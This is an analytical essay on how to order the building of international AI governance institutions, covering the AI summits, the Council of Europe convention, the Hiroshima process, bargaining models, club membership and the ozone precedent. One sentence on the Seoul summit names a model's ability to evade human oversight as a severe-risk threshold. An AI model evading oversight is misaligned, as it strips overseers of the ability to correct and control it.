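# Sequencing International AI Governance: Which Institutions to Build First and Which Foreign Policy Tools Support Each Step

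## What would be put in order, and what already exists?

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and working habits through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Sequencing means choosing the order in which to create institutions, agreements and checks, and deciding what must be in place before each. The order matters because few institutions are working, and no group of governments could plausibly pursue all the proposed ones at once. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos, covers forty-nine proposals for new institutions, from scientific panels to an agency that could inspect AI systems and restrict their use.

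Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses a similar definition, tied to "today's most advanced models". Because the frontier moves, a rule written for one year's most capable models may cover ordinary products a few years later. Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Many proposals for controlling AI begin with chips and data centres because they are physical objects that a government can count. Verification means the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement, from reading a company's own reports to sending inspectors into a data centre.

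### Why states might want joint arrangements

The signatories at Bletchley called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) explains why. A person in one country can use a model from a second country to write malicious code or help make a dangerous chemical, and use the result to attack a third. The harm falls on people who had no say in how the developer built or released the model, which economists call an externality. Strict domestic rules do not solve this, because a state is still exposed to what other states permit.

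Competition makes the problem worse. Advanced AI brings military and economic advantage, so each government has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly as long as its rivals do the same. Dangerous capabilities also become harder to keep in a few hands over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and more actors would need watching.

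States also want access to advanced AI models, a reason for cooperating that has little to do with catastrophe. In June 2026 President Trump told the American developer Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. At their summit that month the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might provide a way around the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The cut-off lasted two weeks, and Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) described persistent unease in Europe about dependence on the United States.

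The world may not need new institutions. Maas and Villalobos describe three alternatives: a government with a large market can regulate alone and let its rules spread to other countries, lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, and existing organisations can expand their mandates. They add that recent trends in world politics have pushed states towards extending existing institutions, and that supporters of new treaties tend to underestimate this.

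### What an international arrangement can do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions and group them into four model institutions. Maas and Villalobos describe seven institutional models. The two schemes overlap heavily, and six functions cover most of what governments argue about.

Building scientific consensus means giving governments a common account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is, without telling them how to respond. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Setting standards is closer to making policy. A body agrees on how developers should test, secure or release models, and often helps national regulators apply those rules. Standards can be influential without being legally binding, as with the Codex Alimentarius, a set of food-safety codes that countries recognise but nobody enforces.

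Less has been written about incident reporting than about any of the other functions. The aim is early warning, so that every government learns of an emergency at the same time and knows that the others know. Maas and Villalobos point to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident as a neglected precedent and found relatively few proposals of this kind for AI.

The review treats verification and enforcement as one model, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the standard example. It helps to separate the two, because inspectors may detect a violation that nobody has the means or the will to punish. Enforcement follows detection and need not involve force. Under a plan by Trager and colleagues that the review describes, an international body would certify each country's oversight of AI, and countries that failed would face trade barriers.

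Finally, sharing benefits means giving countries without frontier developers some access to the technology or the wealth it creates. Ho and colleagues see this partly as development policy and partly as an incentive, since a state may accept oversight in return for access. But a system useful to a hospital or a laboratory may also be useful to a weapons programme.

Both works also discuss joint research projects modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Ho and colleagues add controls on inputs such as chips, which a few states already impose through export controls (national rules on selling technology abroad).

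Ho and colleagues also match functions to aims. Standards and help with implementation are enough if the aim is to harmonise regulation so that companies face one set of rules, but the functions that matter for managing geopolitical rivalry are compliance monitoring and control of inputs. A government worried about trade friction and one worried about an arms race could therefore accept the same list of functions and reasonably order it differently.

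### What exists in December 2026

The summits are the most visible part. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union took part at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In their declaration, they singled out frontier AI and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further and undertook to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to give meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons or to evade human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies signed separate safety commitments.

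The Paris summit in February 2025 went differently. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, for largely different reasons. A British spokesperson wanted more practical clarity on global governance, while DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance warned of "excessive regulation".

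Both governments rejoined the endorsers at New Delhi in February 2026. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) listed them among the first 88, along with China and Russia, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* put the total at 91. The declaration is voluntary, and "secure and trusted AI" is only one of its seven pillars, alongside others such as economic growth, science and workforce skills. The summit series has therefore gained signatures as it moved away from its narrow original subject. This does not show that wider participation caused the shift, because each summit had a different host with its own agenda. Still, endorsing this text is poor evidence that a government would accept any limits.

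Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, wants a joint declaration in Geneva that governments would develop further a year later. He also wants to leave most AI regulation to companies, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026).

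The one treaty in the collection is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU.) A framework convention generally sets aims and procedures first and leaves binding limits to later protocols. This one opened for signature on 5 September 2024. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, not including China. The Dutch government's treaty register entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed the same 21 in late October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU.

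That leaves the treaty some way from taking effect. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Signatories already have a weak duty under the general law of treaties to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but has so far served mostly as a signal.

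Even if the convention entered into force, it would not settle much for frontier AI. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. Each party chooses how to deal with companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine has undertaken to adopt unspecified "other appropriate measures". Since private companies build the leading models, this exemption matters more for frontier AI than the slow pace of ratification.

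The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* outlines how the process led to a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and then, in February 2025, to a reporting framework. Companies describe how they manage risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, publishes the answers. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD states that it does not amount to compliance with any other framework. Twenty-five companies reported in the first year, according to the OECD's deputy head in Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. A simpler second version followed in June 2026, with more closed questions and separate tracks for those who build models and those who deploy them.

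Diplomatic support is much broader than that corporate uptake. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the civil society group CAIDP, records 66 countries in the process's Friends Group in March 2026. The G7 may also add a high-level expert group of its own. The chair's statement on frontier AI, issued after the G7 digital ministers met on 20 October 2026, left that option open, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

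The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) led to a network of AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the United States and China have held official talks on AI.

| Arrangement | Start | Members | Legal force | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
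| AI summit series | November 2023 | Varies: 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, 91 countries and organisations at New Delhi | None | Political consensus |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Binding in form; not in force as of late October 2026 | Human rights norms |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023; company reports since February 2025 | G7, with a Friends Group of 66 countries | None | Code of conduct, voluntary reporting |
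| Network of AI institutes | Statement of intent, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU at the outset | None | Shared testing science |
| UN scientific panel | 2025 | Individual experts | Advisory | Scientific consensus |
| UN Global Dialogue | First meeting July 2026 | Open to all UN members | None | Political discussion |
| US-China channel | First official talks May 2024 | United States, China | None | Exchange of views on risk |

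Nearly all the arrangements in the table build consensus or state norms, so they cover the six functions unevenly. None gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre or sets a penalty for a state that breaks its commitments. Incident reporting is hardly better developed. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) describes it as inconsistent where it happens at all. Ho and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023, when early standards existed but there was "little in the way of implementation support, oversight or certification".

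More activity has not closed the gap. In *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) discuss a report that sorts AI policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are. The number of layers rose from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025. Participants in their dialogue did not think this proliferation was a problem in itself. Knight is more concerned, and argues in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that governments still depend on frontier companies for the information needed to govern those companies. The table supports Knight's view, at least for frontier AI, because another layer of principles is of little use to a government that cannot check a developer's claims.

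### Three questions inside "what first?"

Starting with a scientific panel is a choice of function, starting with the democracies is a choice of countries, and acting before the first disaster is a choice of timing. These choices are compatible, but they are easy to mistake for alternatives because all of them are answers to "what first?"

It is useful to ask what a body will do as well as whether it exists. According to the chronology that Maas and Villalobos relay, the IAEA opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it gained stronger verification powers in 1997. A plan to "found the agency first" could therefore mean verification immediately or decades later.

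The main choice about which countries to include is between a broad forum and a club, a small group of willing states that agrees first and admits others later on its terms. A broad forum may agree only on the weak terms that every member will accept, while a club may produce a regime that the excluded powers ignore.

Timing can mean the order of the steps or when they happen relative to events. Early coordination means setting up institutions before a major AI crisis or before the most powerful systems exist, while late coordination means negotiating in response to a specific crisis or visible harm. A government can be certain that a panel should come before an agency without having a view on whether to set up either before a crisis.

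An institution's function narrows which countries should be members. A crisis hotline needs only two rival countries. A fund for sharing benefits has no purpose without poorer members, and a limit on compute has little effect unless the countries that host the data centres take part.

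## Why does the order matter?

The order affects more than how long the world waits for each institution, because setting up, amending or abandoning one can make later steps easier, harder or impossible. Political scientists call this path dependence. In international agreements it can be technical (states will not seriously negotiate a limit that nobody can check), political (one step creates or removes support for the next) or legal (the founding rules on voting and amendment determine who can block a change). Engineers may remove a technical obstacle, but getting past a veto requires winning over the state that holds it or working around that state.

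### Limits that nobody can check

A precise account of technical dependence comes from Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. He models cooperation between two states in two stages. They first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers a different one, though either is better than no deal. Then they have to keep the deal, and each can gain for a while by cheating. The first state will comply only if

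r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here z is the state's yearly benefit from the deal, a is what it earns per year by cheating undetected, and c is what it loses per year after cooperation collapses. Δ is the time the other side needs to detect a violation and respond, and r is the rate at which the state discounts the future. A matching condition holds for the second state.

Suppose, for illustration, that z is 0.5, c is 1 and r is 10% a year. If cheating earns 2 a year, the deal holds even if detection takes almost seven years. If cheating earns 10, detection has to take less than 18 months. So if governments think a short secret lead in AI would be very valuable, they need fast detection before any limit is worth signing.

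When no deal passes the test, states have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects them to discuss how monitoring might work, sign vague texts (sometimes framework agreements) or not negotiate at all. The early Cold War roughly fits this pattern. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and the two superpowers spent six years negotiating a comprehensive nuclear test ban without success, largely because they disagreed about how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them. In 1963 they settled for a narrower ban that each side could check from outside the other's territory. Satellites later allowed the same kind of checking for SALT I, the 1972 agreement on missiles and missile defences.

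Fearon treats monitoring as only part of the explanation. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely and that Washington should not give up this advantage without getting much in return. Better inspections would probably not have changed his mind.

With biological weapons, governments agreed on the ban first. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without any formal means of verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991, employing more than 50,000 people. Other governments learned the programme's scale from defectors. Experts began studying verification measures in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in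 2001, arguing that a cheater could still hide significant work. Insisting on verification from the start might have left the world with no ban at all, because biological research is unusually hard to inspect.

### Lasting agreements are harder to reach

Suppose states can detect cheating. Fearon's second result is that a longer-lasting agreement is easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. A state that cares about future benefits has more to lose by cheating. It also has more to gain by holding out for better terms, because it will live with those terms for longer. If the two deals are worth x and y to the first state, with x the larger, and talks do not succeed at once, the average wait for agreement is

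(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of going without a deal. In one of Fearon's examples both costs are 5, the gap between the deals is 1 and the discount rate is 10%. The average wait is then a year. With a discount rate of 2%, it would be five years.

This is a reason to begin with agreements that expire or come up for review, and to leave a permanent agency until later. It is a weaker reason when many states are negotiating, because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. France and Germany threatened to go ahead without Britain in the talks on the Single European Act, the treaty that prepared the European single market.

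An existing forum can also make later bargains easier. Fearon points to the GATT negotiating rounds, held under the postwar trade agreement, where no government wanted to be blamed if talks collapsed. Repeated talks create precedents that negotiators can rely on. A modest forum might therefore be useful even if its first agreement achieves little.

The main limitation of Fearon's model is that states can choose between only two deals. Real negotiators can compromise between the two, and Fearon concedes that when they can, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether a longer time horizon causes more delay.

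### Starting small

Political dependence is easiest to see in the choice of founding members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that an organisation that starts small will tend to achieve deeper cooperation than one that starts with many members. In their model, the members vote on a single level of cooperation for the whole group. Take eleven states ranked from most to least cooperative, and let a simple majority decide. If all eleven join at once, the sixth state's preference prevails. If the first five begin alone, the third state's preference prevails, and they can admit others once those states have become more willing. (Downs and colleagues assume a two-thirds majority, but the logic is the same.)

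In a hypothetical example, five states, A to E, prefer strictness levels of 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1. Any change needs unanimity, and a state joins only if the level is at most 1.5 times its preference. If all five start together, they get no further than level 1, because E vetoes anything higher. If A and B start alone, they settle on 8. C will accept up to 9, so it joins. It would prefer 6, but A and B can veto any reduction. D and E will accept only up to 4.5 and 1.5, so they stay out.

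| Founders | Founding level | Who joins later | Final members | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | B | 2 | 10 |
| A, B | 8 | C | 3 | 8 |
| A, B, C | 6 | Nobody | 3 | 6 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 | Nobody | 4 | 3 |
| All five | 1 | Nobody left | 5 | 1 |

The second and third rows end with the same three members under the same voting rule, yet one group is at level 8 and the other at level 6. The only difference is when C joined. But starting with as few states as possible is not always best, because if A starts alone at level 10, C never joins. The result also depends on how much strictness a newcomer will tolerate. If C accepted at most 1.3 times its preferred level, it would stay out of the club at level 8 too.

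Some later theory also supports starting small. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a small first coalition can grow large over time. In the model, the choice is between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

But starting with a few states can also alienate those left out. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) notes that some states have refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions because they had no part in drafting them, and have pressed for a UN process instead. None of the states in the table cares who wrote the rules. If C did, it might reject a level of 8 from A and B that it would have accepted had it taken part in the negotiations.

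Excluded states can also build their own institutions. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues saw signs that two separate systems of AI governance were forming, one with China and one without. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the risk that dissatisfied countries will look for a more favorable forum or create rival bodies that undermine the first ones. Once that has happened, an excluded state would have to be persuaded to leave another institution before joining the original one.

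### Does breadth have to cost depth?

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the case for restricting membership to one assumption, that every member must adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set different requirements for different states, a reluctant member does not weaken the others' commitments. Suppose two committed countries and one reluctant country share a polluted sea. The reluctant country wants a high pollution limit for itself, but it gains nothing if the other two pollute more.

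Gilligan works through a case with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty that includes all five cuts the total to about 2.2, while one that leaves out the fifth state cuts it only to about 3.5. This is partly because the fifth state still emits 2 units, and partly because the other four cut less, emitting about 1.5 units together compared with 0.8 under the wider treaty. When the fifth state makes even a modest cut, the others benefit, and the state proposing the treaty can ask more of them in return.

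In Gilligan's model, if any invited state refuses, no treaty takes effect in that round, so no state can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. This matters because the fifth state would be better off outside a treaty among the other four. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. Outside the model, a reluctant state often can stay out while others sign, so a broad start may need a reward for joining or a penalty for refusing.

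The evidence from trade agreements is mixed on whether including more states means shallower commitments. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that this trade-off exists when a group of states makes its first agreement but should be absent from follow-up agreements. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* considers the opposite pattern in the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization: even if there is no trade-off at the start, a body that decides by consensus may become less effective as it admits more members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the question is too simple, because depth has several dimensions. For instance, an AI agreement could have strict reporting requirements but loose limits.

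For AI, then, much depends on whether a rule can vary between countries. Reporting duties and the deadline for starting to test models can vary. A ceiling on dangerous capabilities has to be the same for all members, because it protects nobody if one of them may train a model that the others have agreed is too dangerous.

### When the danger lies outside the club

Pollution adds up, so every country that cuts its emissions helps. Some AI risks work differently, because a single careless developer could cause the harm. In the five-state example, assuming that states outside the club keep to the level they prefer, E stays at level 1 in every row of the table. If safety depends on the least careful state, all five starting points are equally bad, and A and B gain nothing by beginning at level 8.

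In a less extreme case, each of the five states independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. If A, B and C each cut their risk to 0.5%, the total falls to about 11%, which is a worthwhile reduction. But if E's risk is 20%, the total can't fall below 20%, however careful the others are. The club might even make things worse if its rules slowed its own developers enough for E's to take the lead.

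A club of willing states may leave out the state that matters most. Still, Roberts and colleagues suggest that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the key risks, because the capacity to develop AI is so concentrated. That may not remain enough. As training gets cheaper, a club will have to keep admitting members to cover every dangerous developer.

### Founding rules can lock in early choices

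The Wassenaar Arrangement is an example of legal dependence. It is a voluntary group, founded in 1996, whose members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export each should control. All its decisions require consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates to the lists, so other members have had to introduce controls outside the arrangement. They cannot expel Russia, because the arrangement has no formal procedure for it and some members would object anyway.

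In the five-state example, unanimity likewise lets A and B stop C from weakening the rules, but it would also let C stop them from tightening the rules if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they had thought. A founding group that expects the technology to change quickly should worry at least as much about how it will amend the rules as about how strict they are at first.

If all five states decide by majority vote instead, the middle preference wins and the level is 6. D and E will not accept that, and since states can generally refuse to sign, they leave. A, B and C vote again and settle on 8, the same level they would have reached if A and B had started alone. The order of entry therefore matters much less under majority rule, at least while states are free to leave. But powerful states rarely let others outvote them on matters of security.

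One compromise would be to make the core obligations hard to change and the technical lists easy to update. Members would need to agree even to this at the start, since a member that already holds a veto has little reason to give it up later.

### Ozone: the framework first and the limits later

Supporters of a staged approach often cite the treaties that protect the ozone layer. The first, the Vienna Convention, dates from March 1985. According to a Turkish government summary, *Vienna Convention*, states agreed to cooperate on research, to monitor the ozone layer and the production of CFCs (the main chemicals at issue), and to share information. They accepted no binding controls or targets. Governments then worked on a protocol with controls, and adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

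The protocol turned the convention's principles into binding rules on production and use, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. It took effect in January 1989 with 29 states and the European Community. Membership was far from universal, but Gilligan notes that these members accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption. Amendments in 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999, listed in United Nations records, extended the controls to more chemicals. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Every UN member has now ratified both the convention and the protocol, according to the Liechtenstein government's *International conventions*, and the ozone hole over Antarctica is slowly recovering.

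The ozone regime shows all three kinds of dependence. Monitoring and research came before the limits. The first limits covered most of the problem, and governments then widened them through an amendment procedure. The regime also dealt with the incentive to stay out. LegaCarta's *Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* describes a requirement for states to close their borders to harmful substances and devices containing them, and a fund that helps developing countries adopt cleaner technologies.

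AI shares one of these advantages: a few countries account for most frontier development, as a few once did for CFC consumption. It lacks several others. The ozone negotiators had a single, well-defined problem and could write a list of chemicals. Roberts and colleagues describe AI policy as a set of loosely connected problems, with no agreement on its boundaries or even on what counts as harm. In 2024 they found Britain more concerned with long-term safety and the EU with harms already occurring. A framework convention could give such governments a place to debate their priorities, but it would not by itself produce a list of things to ban.

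CFCs also had substitutes, so a country that gave them up could still have refrigerators. No substitute for a frontier model offers the same military and commercial advantage without the same risks, so a government that accepts a limit on AI gives up more. And ozone damage built up gradually, so governments could start with weak limits and correct them later. They might not have that chance after a single release of a dangerous model.

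Treaties are also slow compared with AI progress. Almost four years passed between the Vienna Convention and the day the Montreal Protocol took effect, which was quick for a treaty. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a fixed level of AI performance would fall by a factor of nearly eighty in that time. If negotiators wrote a compute threshold into a framework convention, developers could be training far more capable models below it by the time the first binding limits applied.

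## Should states build institutions before a crisis or after one?

Both sides of this debate agree that AI moves faster than diplomacy, since a treaty can take years to produce binding limits and AI changes every few months. Some people conclude that states should start negotiating at once. Others conclude that early negotiation is wasted effort, and that states should instead prepare to act when a crisis gives them a reason to.

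### The case for building first

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) want governments to start building an international AI agency now. Both took part in the UN's advisory body on AI, and they published the article on 6 July 2026, in the week of the first UN Global Dialogue. They identify problems with the speed, fragmentation, accountability and equity of the present arrangements, and also make a claim about cost.

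The most direct argument for building institutions before a crisis is speed. AI capabilities advance faster than governments can legislate, regulators can hire staff, or courts can assign responsibility. If an institution takes years to build and a new danger takes months to appear, starting after the danger appears means the institution will be late. This argument holds as long as an institution begun early still suits the danger when it arrives, and opponents of early building doubt that it will.

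Chesterman and Hall observe that the EU, the United States, China, Britain and Singapore are all moving in different directions, while most other states will import rules they had no say in writing. This fragmentation is a reason to build a common institution at some point. To justify building one now, they would also need to argue that separate rules become harder to reconcile as regulators and companies invest in them, which the path dependence discussed above makes plausible.

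The argument about accountability needs a similar extra step. Leading companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability, but delay makes this worse only if their political influence is growing. There is some evidence of such influence. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that in September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk spoke to President Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and succeeded in stalling it. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a coordinated slowdown that same month, so the industry was divided.

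The equity argument is that AI will widen existing gaps in computing power, data, talent and bargaining power unless governments act deliberately. Timing probably matters more to this argument than Chesterman and Hall spell out. A country without frontier developers has a seat at the UN, but nobody is likely to invite it to an emergency summit. If governments agree on the main rules at such a summit, that country will have had no say in them.

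Chesterman and Hall claim that building guardrails before a disaster is "almost always cheaper" than repairing the damage. That may well be true of the disasters that happen, but governments have to pay for guardrails before they know which ones will. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and a disaster would cost 1,000. If the safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from 4% to 2%, it saves 20 on average and is worth buying. If it cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it saves only 5 on average, which is less than it costs, even though repairing the damage would still cost 100 times as much as the safeguard. Chesterman and Hall estimate neither the chance of a disaster nor how far an agency would reduce it. They also accept that the first crisis could be a cyberattack, a financial shock, a collapse in part of the labour market or a biological incident, and one agency could hardly do much about all four.

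### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Another argument for acting early is that rivals should find it easier to agree on fair terms while neither knows who will come out ahead. Suppose two states are racing for a prize worth 100. The loser gets nothing, and there is a 20% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If they stop racing, they avoid the disaster and can divide the 100 between them. Each state will accept a deal only if its share is at least what it expects to get from racing, which is 80% of the prize multiplied by its own estimate of its chance of winning.

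| What the two states believe | A's minimum share | B's minimum share | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance | 40 | 40 | Yes, including an equal split |
| A has an 80% chance and B has 20% | 64 | 16 | Yes, but only on terms that favour A |
| Each thinks its own chance is 80% | 64 | 64 | No, because the demands add up to 128 |

Uncertainty about who will win the race helps states reach a deal only if it makes both modest about their chances. Early in a race, when little has happened to prove either state wrong, both are often confident of winning instead. States can still reach a deal when one is clearly ahead, but the other has to accept worse terms.

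Washington, at least, no longer seems modest about its chances in the AI race. In September 2026 Trump said that he had not wanted to do much with China on AI "because we're leading", and asked why he would want to do anything, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He also said that the race would have no second place. A government that believes this will want most of the benefits before it agrees to slow down. So anyone who relies on uncertainty about the winner has to explain how to restore that uncertainty, or offer the leader terms that reflect its lead.

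### The case against early institutions

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that preventive international governance of AI is close to impossible. The essay is undated but refers to events of early 2025. Leicht thinks advocates of early institutions treat the problem as one of coordination, as if a clever design could satisfy everyone. In his view no such design exists, because the states that matter do not want preventive governance.

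Leicht's main example is the United States. Most frontier models come from there, and it controls much of the supply chain for AI chips, so an agreement without it would achieve little. Yet it needs little from other countries, because Americans could change how companies develop or deploy AI mostly through their own state and federal institutions. Leicht adds that other countries would distrust a process led by China for fear of upsetting Washington, and that verification would expose secrets both powers guard closely. He thinks the middle powers know less about AI than the two governments they want to constrain and have no leverage over them. This contradicts Chesterman and Hall, who expect countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore to build momentum while the two great powers hold back.

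Events in June 2026 fit his description of the United States. Besides restricting access to Anthropic's models, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its GPT-5.6 model, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. Washington did not need a treaty for either step. But orders of this kind do not reach Chinese developers, so Leicht's claim that the United States needs little from others depends on an American lead. As that lead shrinks, Chinese restraint becomes more valuable to Washington. (So far the administration has responded to Chinese competition by wanting to go faster.)

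The United States and China may also see AI safety differently. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Xi's more cautious tone is easy to adopt and does not show that China would accept inspections, but it is a reason not to assume that every great power shares the American attitude.

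Leicht also argues that governments disagree about how much AI matters. He cites an American plan to divide countries into three tiers, with only the top tier free to import unlimited advanced AI chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers. Leicht argues that governments that understood the importance of these chips would have fought hard over their places, and he saw no such fight. This was decent evidence in 2025, but Europe's worries in 2026 about access to American models suggest that governments have since begun to recognize AI's importance.

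Leicht's last objection is that governments' priorities change. Even if a researcher found a proposal that suited every government today, those governments would change their views of AI several times before they finished negotiating. He cites the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer products. Then AI became a matter of economic policy and national politics, and decisions moved from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government, who saw little reason to honour compromises that others had made for other purposes. Leicht says the Act almost failed.

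The EU AI Act did pass, though, in June 2024. The EU had a permanent legislature and established procedures that let governments reopen the text and still finish it. An international negotiation about AI would have neither. The example therefore supports Leicht's warning about early bargains and, to some extent, his opponents' case for a standing body in which states can renegotiate.

### Keeping proposals ready

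Leicht expects many small openings for agreement and does not recommend doing nothing until disaster strikes. He describes four kinds of event that might create these openings: AI misuse that threatens states, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, an arms race that becomes too expensive for the leaders, and economic disruption that causes mass migration. Each would produce an agreement on one narrow subject, which heads of government would settle in a hurry with whatever advisers they could gather.

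Leicht admits that this is a dangerous way to make policy. The peacemakers at Versailles in 1919 sidelined their experts because the experts' ideas did not suit the public's desire to punish Germany. To avoid a repeat, he wants to teach governments that often mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar, Germany and India, enough about AI to be useful, and to keep workable proposals "in the drawer". These should be narrow, quick to carry out, written in the language of their policy field, and divided into parts that ministers can adopt separately. A hypothetical example is a short agreement to report AI-enabled attacks on power grids within a day, with an inspection clause that ministers could delete without undermining the rest.

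Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reached a similar view in 2026 from a different starting point. They are unsure how soon AI will automate AI research or how dangerous that would be, so they look for "low-regret" policies that would do little harm if the fears proved wrong. They worry that political leaders under pressure would otherwise adopt badly designed measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. The institute's 23 suggestions include more transparency about automated research and faster work on verification technology. The institute also aims to extend the American lead in AI, which is harder to see as low-regret because it could make China less willing to cooperate.

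*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. These events of June 2026 show that a government that has not prepared intermediate measures has to choose between tolerating a risk and switching off a product that people all over the world are using.

### The 1922 and 2015 precedents

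One of Leicht's two examples of a reactive agreement that worked for a time is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. In his account, the naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War despite its cost and every reasonable argument against it. It stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for a larger fleet.

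This is good evidence that incentives matter more than well-drafted proposals. It is weaker evidence for waiting for a crisis, because no naval disaster led the powers to negotiate. Instead, the race had become a burden to the countries that were winning it. The equivalent for AI would be a government that found its lead too expensive to maintain, and the US government showed no sign of this in 2026. Battleships are also large, slow to build and easy to count. A four-year wait was tolerable in 1922 but would be much riskier with AI, given how quickly training gets cheaper. The treaty did not last either, as Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave and the limits lapsed two years later.

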